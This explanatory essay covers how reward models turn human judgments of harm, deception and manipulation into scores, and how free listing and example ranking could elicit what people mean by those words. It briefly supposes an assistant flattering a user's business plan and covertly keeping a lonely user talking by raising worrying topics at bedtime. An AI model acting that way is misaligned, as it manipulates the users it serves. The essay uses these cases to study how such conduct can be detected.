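# Eliciting what people mean by harm, deception and manipulation in order to train reward models

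## What a reward model learns from a word such as "harmful"

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of AI-written text a numerical score for how good it is. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they fit the reward model to human judgments. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

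Many of those judgments concern safety. Developers ask people, in ordinary words, which answer is more harmful or whether a message is deceptive or manipulative. Two people who both use such a word with ease may still disagree about what it covers. To find out what people mean by a word, anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers ask them to list whatever it brings to mind, rank examples, judge invented cases that differ in one detail, or think about its meaning and debate it. How much any of this would improve a reward model is mostly an open question.

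### From pairs of answers to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early standard recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The developers first trained a language model to follow instructions, using roughly 10,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on 33,000 prompts, each with several answers that people had compared. Finally, they used the reward model to train the instruction-following model on another 31,000 prompts. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number.

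What links the numbers to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. The training penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The loss is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. In the second case, the training step pulls the two scores closer together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

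Only the difference between two scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and no point on the scale marks where harm begins. A rater who has to pick the more harmful of two harmless answers will still pick one, and the model will learn to rank that answer as more harmful. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on pairs it has not seen and on the behaviour it produces downstream, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute quantity.

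### Where the word comes in

The word "harmful" enters a reward model's training through the data, as the formula has no term for harm. It can appear in the question raters answer, in a written definition or rubric, or as a label in a classifier's training set.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic invited crowdworkers to provoke an assistant into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language. At each turn, the researchers showed the workers two replies and asked which was more harmful. They did not try to define "harmful" and mostly let the workers interpret it. They discarded pairs on which a worker had expressed only the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference. Reward models trained on the harmfulness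 comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the helpfulness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. The quality that raters have in mind clearly matters a great deal, but the two sets also contained different conversations, so the wording of the question does not fully explain the result.

A rubric specifies some of what Bai and colleagues left to intuition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that rates the harm in a reply from 1 to 5, where 2 means petty, reversible wrongdoing, 4 means that the content enables violence or large-scale harm, and 5 means catastrophe. The judge must rate what the reply provides and ignore what the user asked for, so a refusal of a monstrous request scores 1. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which builds rewards from a written constitution, uses the term "operational harm" in its prompts. One prompt instructs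 a model to make a draft less harmful by replacing specific instructions with a vague remark that the thing is possible. Anthropic's workers were also looking for replies that viciously insult the user. Such a reply, if it enables nothing, would probably score near the bottom of the 1-to-5 scale, and the revision prompt would not help because the reply contains no instructions to replace.

To train a classifier, people label each text on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this training for solutions to maths problems, where the label y is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the model outputs a probability p that the solution is correct. The loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. A safety classifier can take the same form, with "harmful" and "not harmful" as its labels. Unlike pairwise comparisons, these labels mark a boundary between harmful and harmless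 texts, but they don't record how harmful a text is, so a crude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent may both be labelled "harmful".

### What one can find out about a word

Asking people what "deceptive" means sounds like one task. It is several, and an ordinary sale is enough to pull them apart.

A man selling his car knows that the gearbox is failing. When the buyer asks whether the car has given him any trouble, he replies that it started first time every morning last winter, which is true. The buyer takes this as a "no" and buys the car. Marta, a friend of theirs, says that deception means telling someone something false. This is her *stated definition*, and by it the seller did not deceive the buyer. But when asked about this sale, she says that of course he did, and she judges other people who mislead with true remarks the same way. The pattern in her verdicts is her *applied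 concept*. Once someone points out the mismatch, Marta has to revise either her definition or her verdicts. She might widen the definition to any remark made in order to leave a false impression, and then hear about a friend who steers the conversation away from a surprise party. She might accept that this is deception too, only a kind one, or narrow the definition again. The meaning she would stand by after considering reasons, hard cases and consequences is her *endorsed meaning*, which may differ from both her definition and her first verdicts.

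The sale also calls for three separate judgments about the case itself. *Membership* is whether the sale counts as deception at all, and Marta says it does. *Typicality* is how good an example of deception it is. A flat lie about the mileage would be a better example, and so would telling a friend that her awful haircut looks wonderful. *Severity* is how bad the deception is. The sale is less typical than the haircut lie but more severe, because the buyer loses thousands and the friend loses little.

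Psychologists have long measured some of these separately. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares the concepts of people and language models, draws on one classic dataset with typicality ratings for 552 items in ten categories and another that records both typicality and certainty of membership for 449 items in 18 categories. The items are things like oranges, squashes, dresses and sticking plasters, so the ratings don't show how people sort cases of deception.

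A pairwise question mixes judgments of severity with judgments of typicality. If you ask a hundred people whether the seller's reply or the haircut lie is more deceptive, some will go by severity and pick the seller's reply, while others will go by typicality and pick the haircut lie, because it is a plain lie. If 60 pick the seller's reply, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers puts the two scores about 0.41 apart. The gap would be the same if all hundred had gone by severity, found it a close call and split 60–40. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference; the resulting score also depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they chose.

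### Whether shared concepts must come first

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems and people need to share concepts before anyone can try to give the systems human values. They begin with the example of a young child who watches juice being poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one and believes the tall glass holds more. An adult and that child may both want fair shares and still quarrel over the juice because they understand volume differently.

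Two speakers can share a word without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit sits in the grass. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Similarly, one image classifier had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. People can usually assume that their concepts roughly match because they have similar bodies and experiences. If one person thinks of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, they can still talk about apples. There is much less reason to assume that an AI system's concepts match ours. RLHF, according to Rane and colleagues, "operates at the behavioral level", and nobody knows whether it leads a system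 to form human-like concepts.

A reward model's scores could agree with the raters on every training pair and still track lists of chemicals and swear words rather than harm. But it is doubtful that all the work on concepts has to be finished before any work on values can begin, because children learn about volume partly by sharing juice, and Rane and colleagues themselves say that people bring their concepts into line through interaction. It seems safer to claim only that someone who gets a person's concepts wrong will make mistakes about that person's values.

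*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) supports the modest claim with an experiment on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. In the paper's example, Alice prefers the bakery to the fast-food place but buys her coffee at the fast-food place because she does not realise that she could reach the bakery by cutting through an unlocked building. A program that assumes she knows the layout concludes that she likes fast food. The experiment recreated this situation in grid mazes with passable squares that some walkers overlook. In the hardest of the four scenarios, a program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong, while one that also inferred how the walker saw the maze was right. Of 100 human participants, 70% inferred the walker's true preference in that scenario,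 against 98% or 99% in the other three. The second program's judgments correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the first, but each correlation rests on just four scenarios.

The same paper gives a bound on how much a program can lose by ignoring the walker's picture of the maze. The bound is proportional to the mismatch between that picture and the real maze, and to γ/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight the program gives to each step relative to the one before. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The bound is the largest possible loss, and the actual loss may be smaller. The maze experiment is also very different from training a reward model for text. It involved no safety words and no comparisons of answers, and not knowing about an unlocked door looks more like a missing fact than a different meaning.

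One obvious reply is that raters can judge an answer without analysing the word, much as people spot an ungrammatical sentence without knowing any grammar. Bai and colleagues similarly expect human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Their results give this reply some support. Without anyone having to define "harmful", their reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, while another group had reported a mean human score of 75%.

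A reward model can learn the wrong preferences when raters cannot see what matters. A rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Bai and colleagues found that their raters often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In their worst test case, a user asks how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly favoured a fluent reply that gets the number of electors wrong over one that admits to not knowing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model made this mistake because a person had written the example, whereas all the training answers came from language models.

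Manipulation is harder still. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that users may not notice it reliably, that philosophers and ordinary people disagree about what it is, and that it may appear only some time after a system goes into use. A better definition would not by itself make people better at noticing manipulation, but it could settle what raters should look for. If manipulation requires an intention, raters have to decide whether a chatbot can have one, so the paper leans towards a definition that leaves intention out.

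*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, looks for ways to correct for the limited attention, biases and moral blind spots of human judges, for instance by weighting answers by confidence or letting raters discuss a case first. It assumes that each output has a true quality that could in theory be known. That is reasonable for computer code, which runs or fails to run, but part of the difficulty with "manipulative" is deciding what the true answer would be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems learn what such evaluative words mean, because a bare preference leaves out the reasons behind it. The paper supports this proposal with philosophical argument and does not test it by training a reward model.

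A direct test would train one reward model on ordinary comparisons and another on data that reflects what people had first said about the word, then check both against judgments that people endorse on reflection. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and a non-exhaustive search of preprints in late 2026 found no reward model trained on free lists or example rankings for "harmful", "deceptive" or "manipulative". In related work, *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares the examples that people list with those from language models, but for everyday Italian categories. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does train a reward model through named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, but it takes the names as given. Because labelling every concept for every pair of answers would cost too much, its method collects only the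 labels estimated to be most informative.

OpenAI has come closest to eliciting what people mean by "harmful". Its CoVal dataset pairs prompts on value-laden topics with rubrics written by members of the public, which describe what they wanted a model to do and avoid in reply to each prompt. Each rubric applies to a single prompt, so the rubrics don't define "harmful" in general. Separately, OpenAI asked people for their views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the wording in response.

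## Free listing: what people name when given a term

OpenAI's public rubrics describe what people want from one answer at a time. To learn what people have in mind when they hear "manipulation" on its own, a researcher can ask them to list every kind of manipulation they can think of. Anthropologists call this *free listing* and have used it for about half a century. In *AnthroTools*, a guide to their software for analysing such lists, Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) mention studies of the animals people know, the plants they use against intestinal worms and the things they think gods dislike. Researchers assume that the items people name earliest and most often are the ones that come to mind most readily, and they call this readiness *salience*. All the studies below concern human concepts, and none trained a reward model.

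### The prompt

A researcher can ask people for members of a category ("List all the kinds of manipulation you can think of") or for its features ("What makes something manipulative?"). People might answer the first prompt with guilt-tripping and flattery, and the second by writing that manipulation is sneaky or plays on someone's feelings. A developer could use the members to decide which situations to include in a training set, and the features to word a rubric.

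With looser prompts, people also name things they only associate with the term. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane point out that someone who hears "dog" may think of "cat", which is not a kind of dog. In *Perceiving Different Types of Bad People*, Dimakis (2024) asked 183 students at the University of Oregon to picture real people they considered bad and describe them. Sixteen students wrote that such people are loud. The students then rated each of their own answers from 1 (someone with this trait is definitely not a bad person) to 9 (definitely a bad person). Loudness averaged 4.3, so the students who named it associated it with bad people but didn't think it makes a person bad.

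The form of the question can also affect whether people give examples or definitions. In *The typicality effect in basic needs*, Pölzler and Hannikainen (2022) asked 95 people in the United States and Britain "What are basic needs?" and told them to list at least ten things they associated with the idea. Everyone gave examples such as water, food or shelter, and nobody gave a general condition such as "necessary to prevent harm", which is how philosophers tend to define basic needs. Pölzler and Hannikainen take this as a first sign that people store the concept as a set of examples, or an average of them, rather than as a definition. They may be right, but a request for ten things separated by semicolons invites examples even from someone who could have stated a definition.

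An example in the instructions can also influence what people list. Gulliford, Morgan and Jordan (2020), in *A Prototype Analysis of Virtue*, asked 189 British adults to list features of virtue and gave them some features of gratitude as an example. About 8% then listed gratitude or appreciation. Some would surely have done so without the example, but the study can't show how many. A researcher who wants to know what people mean by "manipulative" would do better to use an example from an unrelated topic, such as fruit.

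Requiring a minimum number of answers draws out items that a quick answer would miss, though it risks some padding towards the end of the list. Dimakis gave the students 20 blanks, with a button for more, and required at least ten answers before they could continue. The students wrote 15.6 answers on average.

### Merging the answers

People describe the same thing in many ways, so someone has to decide which answers belong together. Dimakis's students produced 1,211 different descriptions. A team of four dropped modifiers ("completely lacks empathy" became "lacks empathy"), split compound answers and merged phrases that mean the same in ordinary use. They also removed descriptions, such as "Arkansas native", that fewer than five students had given and that fit no larger group. The team argued over the remaining disagreements for several weeks and ended with 103 descriptions.

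Researchers usually check this work by having two people code the answers independently. Pölzler and Hannikainen report a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A high kappa shows that the coders applied the scheme consistently, but not that the people who wrote the answers would accept it. For instance, Dimakis's team treated "lacks empathy" and "lacks sympathy" as one trait, and some of the students might have objected.

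How a team groups similar answers matters especially for deception. In Dimakis's final counts, 64% of the students named lying, 9% deceitfulness, 9% being two-faced and 15% being inauthentic. Counted separately, these answers suggest that people think of dishonesty mainly as saying false things, as Marta did when she first defined deception. A team that merged all four under "deceptive" would have reported one very common trait, and its results would no longer distinguish lying from misleading someone with true statements, as a seller might.

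### Turning lists into scores

The simplest score is the share of people who name an item. Most anthropologists also take account of order. Suppose that a person's list has L items and that one of them stands at rank R, where the first item has rank 1. The item's salience for that person is

(L − R + 1) / L

The first item on a list of L items scores 1, and the last scores 1/L. An item's score for the whole group is called Smith's S. To calculate it, the researcher adds up everyone's scores for the item, counting zero for each person who left it out, and divides by the number of people.

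In this invented example, three people list kinds of manipulation. Ana writes lying, guilt-tripping, flattery, and blackmail. Ben writes guilt-tripping and gaslighting. Chloe writes lying, threats, and flattery.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Smith's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Threats | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
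| Gaslighting | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Blackmail | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Flattery comes third here, but a coder might reasonably merge blackmail with threats because blackmail is a sort of threat. The merged item would score 0.25 for Ana and 0.67 for Chloe. Its S would be 0.31, which would put it ahead of flattery even though nobody's list has changed.

Merging can also make one person's list contain the same item twice, as when someone writes both "lying" and "telling fibs". Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software lets the researcher count only the earlier mention, average the two scores or add them. Adding them can push the person's score for the item above 1, and the software then reports an error.

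Smith's S averages an item's salience over everyone, with a zero for each person who didn't list it, so an item that few people name scores low even if they name it early. In the practice data that come with the same software, two of 20 people list peaches, both near the top. Peaches have the highest average salience of any fruit among the people who named them, at 0.88, but the lowest S, at 0.09. The length of a list also affects an item's score. Gaslighting scores 0.50 for second place on Ben's short list, while guilt-tripping scores 0.75 for second place on Ana's longer one, although Ben's list may be short because he was in a hurry.

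Other indices combine frequency and order differently. Pölzler and Hannikainen used one by the linguist Urmas Sutrop, which divides the share of participants who named an item by the item's average position in their lists. All 95 participants named food, at an average position of 1.82, so the formula gives 0.55. The published table has 1 for food and 0.73 for water, which fits the formula only if they divided every score by food's 0.55. Scores from two free-list studies can therefore look comparable when they are on different scales.

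### How many people are enough

Dimakis aimed for 100 to 200 participants, which she describes as standard for such studies and enough to cover a broad range of students. That seems reasonable for the most common answers. Wagner, in *Free Listing Is a Reliable Method for Elucidating the Conceptual Structure*, compared five sets of lists about music and found that the most important terms came up in every set. Samples that were closer in language, time and place produced more similar lists.

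Finding rare answers takes many more people. If 2% of a population would name a certain form of manipulation, the chance that nobody in a sample of 100 names it is about 13%, and with 200 people it falls to about 2%. But researchers often discard answers that only a few people give. If a study of 183 people keeps only answers that at least five of them gave, as Dimakis's did for answers that could not be merged, this form of manipulation has only about a 30% chance of being kept. Such a threshold is sensible for describing a shared cultural picture, but in safety work it may discard the only report of something dangerous.

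A researcher can also estimate how much a score might have changed if other people had taken part. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, criticize most studies for reporting a single number per item and comparing items informally. One of their remedies is bootstrapping. The researcher draws people at random from the original sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The researcher then calculates Smith's S for the new sample and repeats the process many times. Their software, *SalienceBoot*, makes 1,000 such samples by default. The range that holds the middle 95% of the scores can serve as an error range.

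Three draws from Ana, Ben and Chloe can turn out in 27 equally likely ways, few enough to go through them all. In one of them, all three draws pick Ben, who did not mention lying, so lying scores 0. In eight, Ben is never picked and lying scores 1. Lying scores higher than guilt-tripping in 17 of the 27 and lower in the other 10. Three lists are therefore far too few to rank lying above guilt-tripping on the basis of their scores of 0.67 and 0.58. Major-Smith and Purzycki use the same approach to compare two items, or the same item in two groups such as men and women.

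The error range covers only chance differences in who took part. It doesn't measure how the results would have changed if the prompt had been different or a coder had merged blackmail with threats.

### Whether people name the best examples

If people mostly name the clearest cases, free lists could also serve as an easy measure of typicality. Pölzler and Hannikainen tested this by asking 302 new participants to rate 30 possible basic needs from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Items with better ratings had appeared on more lists (a rank correlation of 0.67) and nearer the top (0.73). When the researchers repeated the ratings with 378 people who matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.72, and the two sets of ratings agreed almost perfectly.

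In a third study, 304 people saw the same items one at a time, along with champagne, jewellery and enemies, and pressed a key as fast as they could to say whether each was a basic need. They responded faster to good examples than to poor ones, and faster to items that many people had listed. They were slowest on items they disagreed about, such as sex and employment. Three quite different tasks therefore gave broadly the same ordering, which suggests that the lists reflect more than what people happened to be thinking about at the time.

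The exceptions are more useful for safety work than the overall correlation. Of the 95 people who made lists, only 17 named air and 19 named sleep, while 22 named companionship. Yet raters placed air third among the 30 items in the first sample and second in the other, far above companionship. Pölzler and Hannikainen suggest that people rarely think about breathing because it happens automatically, whereas they have to plan what to eat. Evidently people can leave out a need because it is too obvious to mention, and they may leave out some harms for the same reason.

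These correlations also concern items averaged over whole groups, so they don't show that one person's list predicts that person's other judgments. *Cognitive and cultural models in psychological science* (2023) compared people's free lists about religious beliefs with the same people's answers on a rating scale, in a sample from several cultures, and found no reliable link. A developer matching each rater's list to that rater's labels should probably expect a weak connection.

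Psychologists have a standard method for correcting a list, called *prototype analysis*. One group of people lists the features of a concept. Researchers merge the answers, and a second group rates how central each feature is. The researchers then check whether the central features influence how people think, for instance by testing whether people wrongly remember seeing them.

Gulliford and colleagues did this for virtue. Their 189 participants gave 1,407 answers, which the researchers merged into 127 features and then cut to 99 by dropping those that only one or two people had named. Another 205 people rated the 99 features from 1 (not at all central) to 8 (extremely central). Honesty was both the most frequently listed feature, named by 48% of participants, and the most central, with a rating of 6.68. For other features, the two measures often differed. Fewer than 5% had listed "doing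 the right thing", but it ranked fourth for centrality, while chastity was listed by 12% and ranked 89th. Across all 99 features, the correlation between frequency and centrality was 0.37, much weaker than for basic needs.

Gulliford and colleagues invented 16 characters, gave each of them three features and asked 105 people how virtuous each one was. Contrary to expectation, characters with central features did not score higher on average than characters with features from the middle of the ranking. The highest-rated character was charitable, forgiving and pure, all features from the middle of the ranking. The researchers suggest that people may judge a combination of traits differently from the individual traits. This would also be a problem for reward models, because an assistant's answer usually has several qualities at once.

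### Whether people name the worst examples

Of Dimakis's 183 students, 71% listed rudeness, more than listed anything else, and they gave it an average badness of 6.8 out of 9. Seven students, fewer than 4%, wrote something about child predators, and all seven rated it 9. How often students named something also didn't match how bad they rated it among the forms of manipulation. 45% of the students called bad people manipulative and 4% mentioned gaslighting, but both were rated about 7.6.

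Seven people are too few for a reliable average. But Dimakis expected that some serious traits would not come to mind easily, partly because few people have them, so she also asked the students to rate 70 traits taken from earlier research. On that list, child molestation averaged 8.99 and murder 8.97. Nearly every student rated child molestation as about as bad as anything can be, yet hardly any of them had listed it unprompted. A harm classifier with categories based on the free lists would therefore cover rudeness in detail but could miss some of the most serious harms.

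*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) offers a possible explanation for why people come up with the mild cases. Its first experiment used 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Some participants estimated the average for each quantity and others gave the ideal. A separate group of 100 people typed the first number that came to mind, preferably within five seconds. For television, the average was 3.4 hours, the ideal was 1.6, and the first number to come to mind was 2.9. That number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The average had roughly four times as much weight as the ideal.

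Some of the more troubling quantities were exceptions. For the share of middle-school pupils who are bullied, the figure that came to mind was 19.5%, slightly above the estimated average of 17.6% and so further from the ideal of 0.8%.

For their second experiment, Bear and colleagues made up a hobby, "flubbing", so that nobody would have prior beliefs about it. Each of 400 participants saw how many minutes 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for each amount. Some participants learned that flubbing is healthy and others that more than a few minutes is dangerous, but the amounts did not depend on which they learned. The researchers then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was dangerous. Estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and 41. In a follow-up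 with 101 people, some participants saw the altitude at which people flubbed instead of its healthiness, and altitude affected their answers significantly less than healthiness did.

The second experiment also shows how the two influences combine. Bear and colleagues compared a model that adds frequency and goodness with one that multiplies them:

chance that x comes to mind ∝ frequency(x) × goodness(x) + a small constant

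Suppose one option makes up 60% of cases and has a goodness of 0.1, while another makes up 30% and has a goodness of 0.3. Adding the two numbers for each option ranks the first higher (0.7 to 0.6), but multiplying them ranks the second higher (0.09 to 0.06). The multiplying model fitted participants' answers better, even though the adding model had two more parameters. On this account, options that are common but terrible, or excellent but very rare, are unlikely to come to mind. *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2024) extended this work to children.

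Frequency alone would explain the lists of bad traits just as well as frequency combined with mildness, since students meet far more rude people than murderers. The lists therefore don't show that people asked about harm will always think of harms that are common and not too awful. Bear and colleagues also asked for single numbers, which is a different task from listing ten traits.

*What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022) gives a reason to expect the opposite for some words. Mills and Phillips asked 123 people to list members of everyday categories such as zoo animals, jobs and vegetables, and had other people rate how well various features described each member. Striking zoo animals came to mind more often and quiet ones less often. Another group then had 30 seconds at a time to list animals with a particular feature. The features that made this easy were largely the ones that had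 predicted which animals came to mind. Across seven categories the correlation was 0.61, though it ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants. Mills and Phillips conclude that people search a category using the features that matter most for it, which need not include goodness. They expect the word "crime" to make people think of murder before jaywalking.

They did not test crimes, and only 9% of Dimakis's students mentioned murder. But her prompt asked the students to think of real people, including some who were only somewhat bad, and most students do not know a murderer. The same students might well have put murder first if she had asked for crimes. These results don't show whether "harmful", when it describes a chatbot's answer, would bring to mind insults or instructions for making a bomb. Finding out would take a survey with that exact wording.

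### Reading the gaps

When a person leaves an item out, Smith's S gives it a zero, whatever the reason. The person may have forgotten it or thought it too obvious, as seems to have happened with air. She may also have been interrupted, never have heard of it, find it embarrassing to write down, or believe that it doesn't belong in the category. Only this last reason concerns the meaning of the word, and a researcher can identify it only by naming the item and asking. If Ben left out lying because he thinks a lie is deception and not manipulation, that matters for a reward model that is supposed to score the two separately.

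A list also gives very little information about where a term's boundaries lie. Ana and Chloe both listed flattery as a kind of manipulation, but neither would accuse a waiter of manipulation for praising a customer's choice of wine. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his business plan is brilliant when it is only decent. No one can tell from Ana's and Chloe's lists whether this reply counts as manipulative. A reward model has to score particular answers like this one, many of them borderline, and the kinds people list are too general to show how to score them.

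Covert forms of manipulation are the hardest to elicit with free listing, because people can list only what they have noticed and can put into words. For example, an assistant might bring up a worrying new topic whenever a lonely user is about to say goodnight. Each message could be true and even kind. The user might talk to it for months without thinking of the word "manipulation", and what it does has no everyday name. If developers build training examples from free lists alone, they will miss such cases.

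Dimakis's remedy was to add traits from the research literature, which works only for things that researchers already know about. *Particip-AI* (2024) instead asks members of the public to imagine near-term and more distant uses for AI systems. For each use, participants describe what could go wrong if someone misused the system, or if it failed or performed badly. They also consider the harms and benefits of not developing it. Reasoning from a concrete scenario lets people think of harms they have never experienced. However, the researchers have already divided harm into misuse and failure before anyone answers. A harm that comes from a system working as intended, such as a companion app that people grow too attached to, does not fit neatly into either category.

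Keeping such divisions out is the main reason for using free lists. Psychologists have, for example, a well-known classification of 24 character strengths under six broad virtues, and an earlier study by Ruch and Proyer asked experts and laypeople to sort the strengths into the six groups. Participants in that task could move the strengths around, but they could not object that creativity has nothing to do with virtue. Gulliford and colleagues gave their participants no categories. The resulting features did not include ten of the 24 strengths, among them creativity, curiosity and leadership, or three of the six broad virtues (humanity, temperance and transcendence). For the reasons just given, this doesn't prove that laypeople would reject them, but it suggests that the classification contains a good deal that ordinary speakers don't think of when they hear the word "virtue".

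Free listing also works well across cultures. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane note that it doesn't force people to choose among answers they dislike and that it suits people who find rating scales difficult. *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior* (Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, 2018) studied what more than 600 people in eight places understood by good and bad, in communities that ranged from foragers and herders to people who buy everything they need. The researchers looked for what the communities shared and what was local, then compared people's answers with their behaviour in a game designed to reveal dishonest favouritism. With a ready-made scale, they would have had to decide in advance which traits count as moral in all eight places. Dimakis's results suggest that this can be risky even on one campus, since more socially conservative students tended to be less likely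 to treat racist beliefs as a mark of a bad person and more likely to treat atheism as one.

Merging the answers does reintroduce the researcher's categories, but the original answers are still available. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane count it as an advantage that anyone can recode them under a different scheme. If a developer's policy treats threats and blackmail as separate kinds of manipulation and a critic thinks they are the same, both can go back to what Ana and Chloe wrote. With a multiple-choice survey, they would have to ask everyone again.

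## Ranking and rating examples

A researcher can use *example ranking* to find out whether Ana and Chloe would count the chatbot's praise of a decent business plan as manipulation. The researcher shows them that reply along with several others and asks them to rate or rank the replies. Psychologists developed the method with everyday categories such as birds and furniture, and none of the studies below trained a reward model on the results.

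### Four ways to ask

According to *Typicality*, a review of this research by Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), the most common format is to show people one case at a time and ask how good an example it is, for instance on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings are quick because each person gives only one answer per case. But people use scales differently, and an average can hide what they think. If 80 raters give a case 7 and 20 give it 1, the average is 5.8, although nobody chose 5 or 6. Curley, in *Bayesian estimation of category typicality using ordered probit models*, criticises researchers for averaging lopsided answers like these. An ordered probit model assumes that each case has a position on a hidden continuous scale, which cut-points divide into the available answers. It estimates the positions and cut-points together, so the step from 6 to 7 can be wider than the step from 3 to 4.

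In a full ranking, people put all the cases in order. *The Typicality Ranking Task* describes a version for children. Ranking prevents people from giving every case the same score, but it doesn't show how far apart the cases are. Someone who thinks the top two are nearly equal and the third is far behind will give the same order as someone who thinks the three are evenly spaced. Also, few people could rank 50 cases carefully.

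Paired comparison, the format that developers use to train reward models, breaks ranking into choices between two cases. Five cases make ten pairs, but a hundred make 4,950, so each person usually sees only some of them. Paired comparison can also reveal inconsistencies that a full ranking cannot show. A person might call case A more deceptive than B, B more deceptive than C, and C more deceptive than A. This pattern often means that the person is switching between standards.

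In best–worst choice, people see four or five cases and pick only the two extremes, such as the most and least deceptive. With five cases, those two picks determine the order of seven of the ten pairs, because the top case ranks above the other four and the middle three rank above the bottom one.

The way to turn answers into scores depends on the format. For best–worst choices, a researcher can subtract the number of times people picked a case as least deceptive from the number of times they picked it as most deceptive, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If people saw a case 20 times and picked it as most deceptive nine times and least deceptive three times, it scores 0.30. A case they saw 20 times and picked as most deceptive six times and never as least deceptive gets the same score, although people disagree more sharply about the first case.

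The researcher can use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn paired comparisons into scores, as developers do for reward models. If everyone calls A more deceptive than B, no finite gap between their scores fits best, because a wider gap always brings the predicted share of people choosing A closer to 100%. The researcher then has to add a penalty for extreme scores, and the size of the gap depends partly on that penalty.

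The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the top case from the whole set, then from what remains, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a case is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the cases still available. With three cases scored 2, 1 and 0, the chance that someone ranks them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49.

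### What the question measures

Here are five invented cases of deception, some of them familiar by now:

- **Haircut:** A woman tells a friend that her awful haircut looks wonderful.
- **Mileage:** A seller says that his car has done 40,000 miles when it has done 140,000.
- **Gearbox:** The seller in Marta's story hides a failing gearbox behind a true remark about last winter.
- **Statements:** A fund manager sends his clients forged statements for ten years while he spends their savings.
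- **Party:** A man changes the subject so that his sister won't find out about her surprise party.

Suppose that a rater called Omar orders them by three different questions. His ranks are invented too.

| Case | Most typical | Most clearly deception | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haircut | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Mileage | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gearbox | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Statements | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Party | 5 | 5 | 5 |

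Omar finds the haircut lie the most typical because he hears lies like it every week, whereas he has only read about forged statements. To choose the clearest case of deception, he considers how easily someone could argue that a case isn't deception. Nobody could defend the forger, but a friend might say the haircut lie was just good manners. To choose the worst case, he looks at the damage, so he ranks the gearbox answer above the haircut lie. If he compared the cases in pairs, five of his ten answers would change when the question changed from which is more typical to which is worse.

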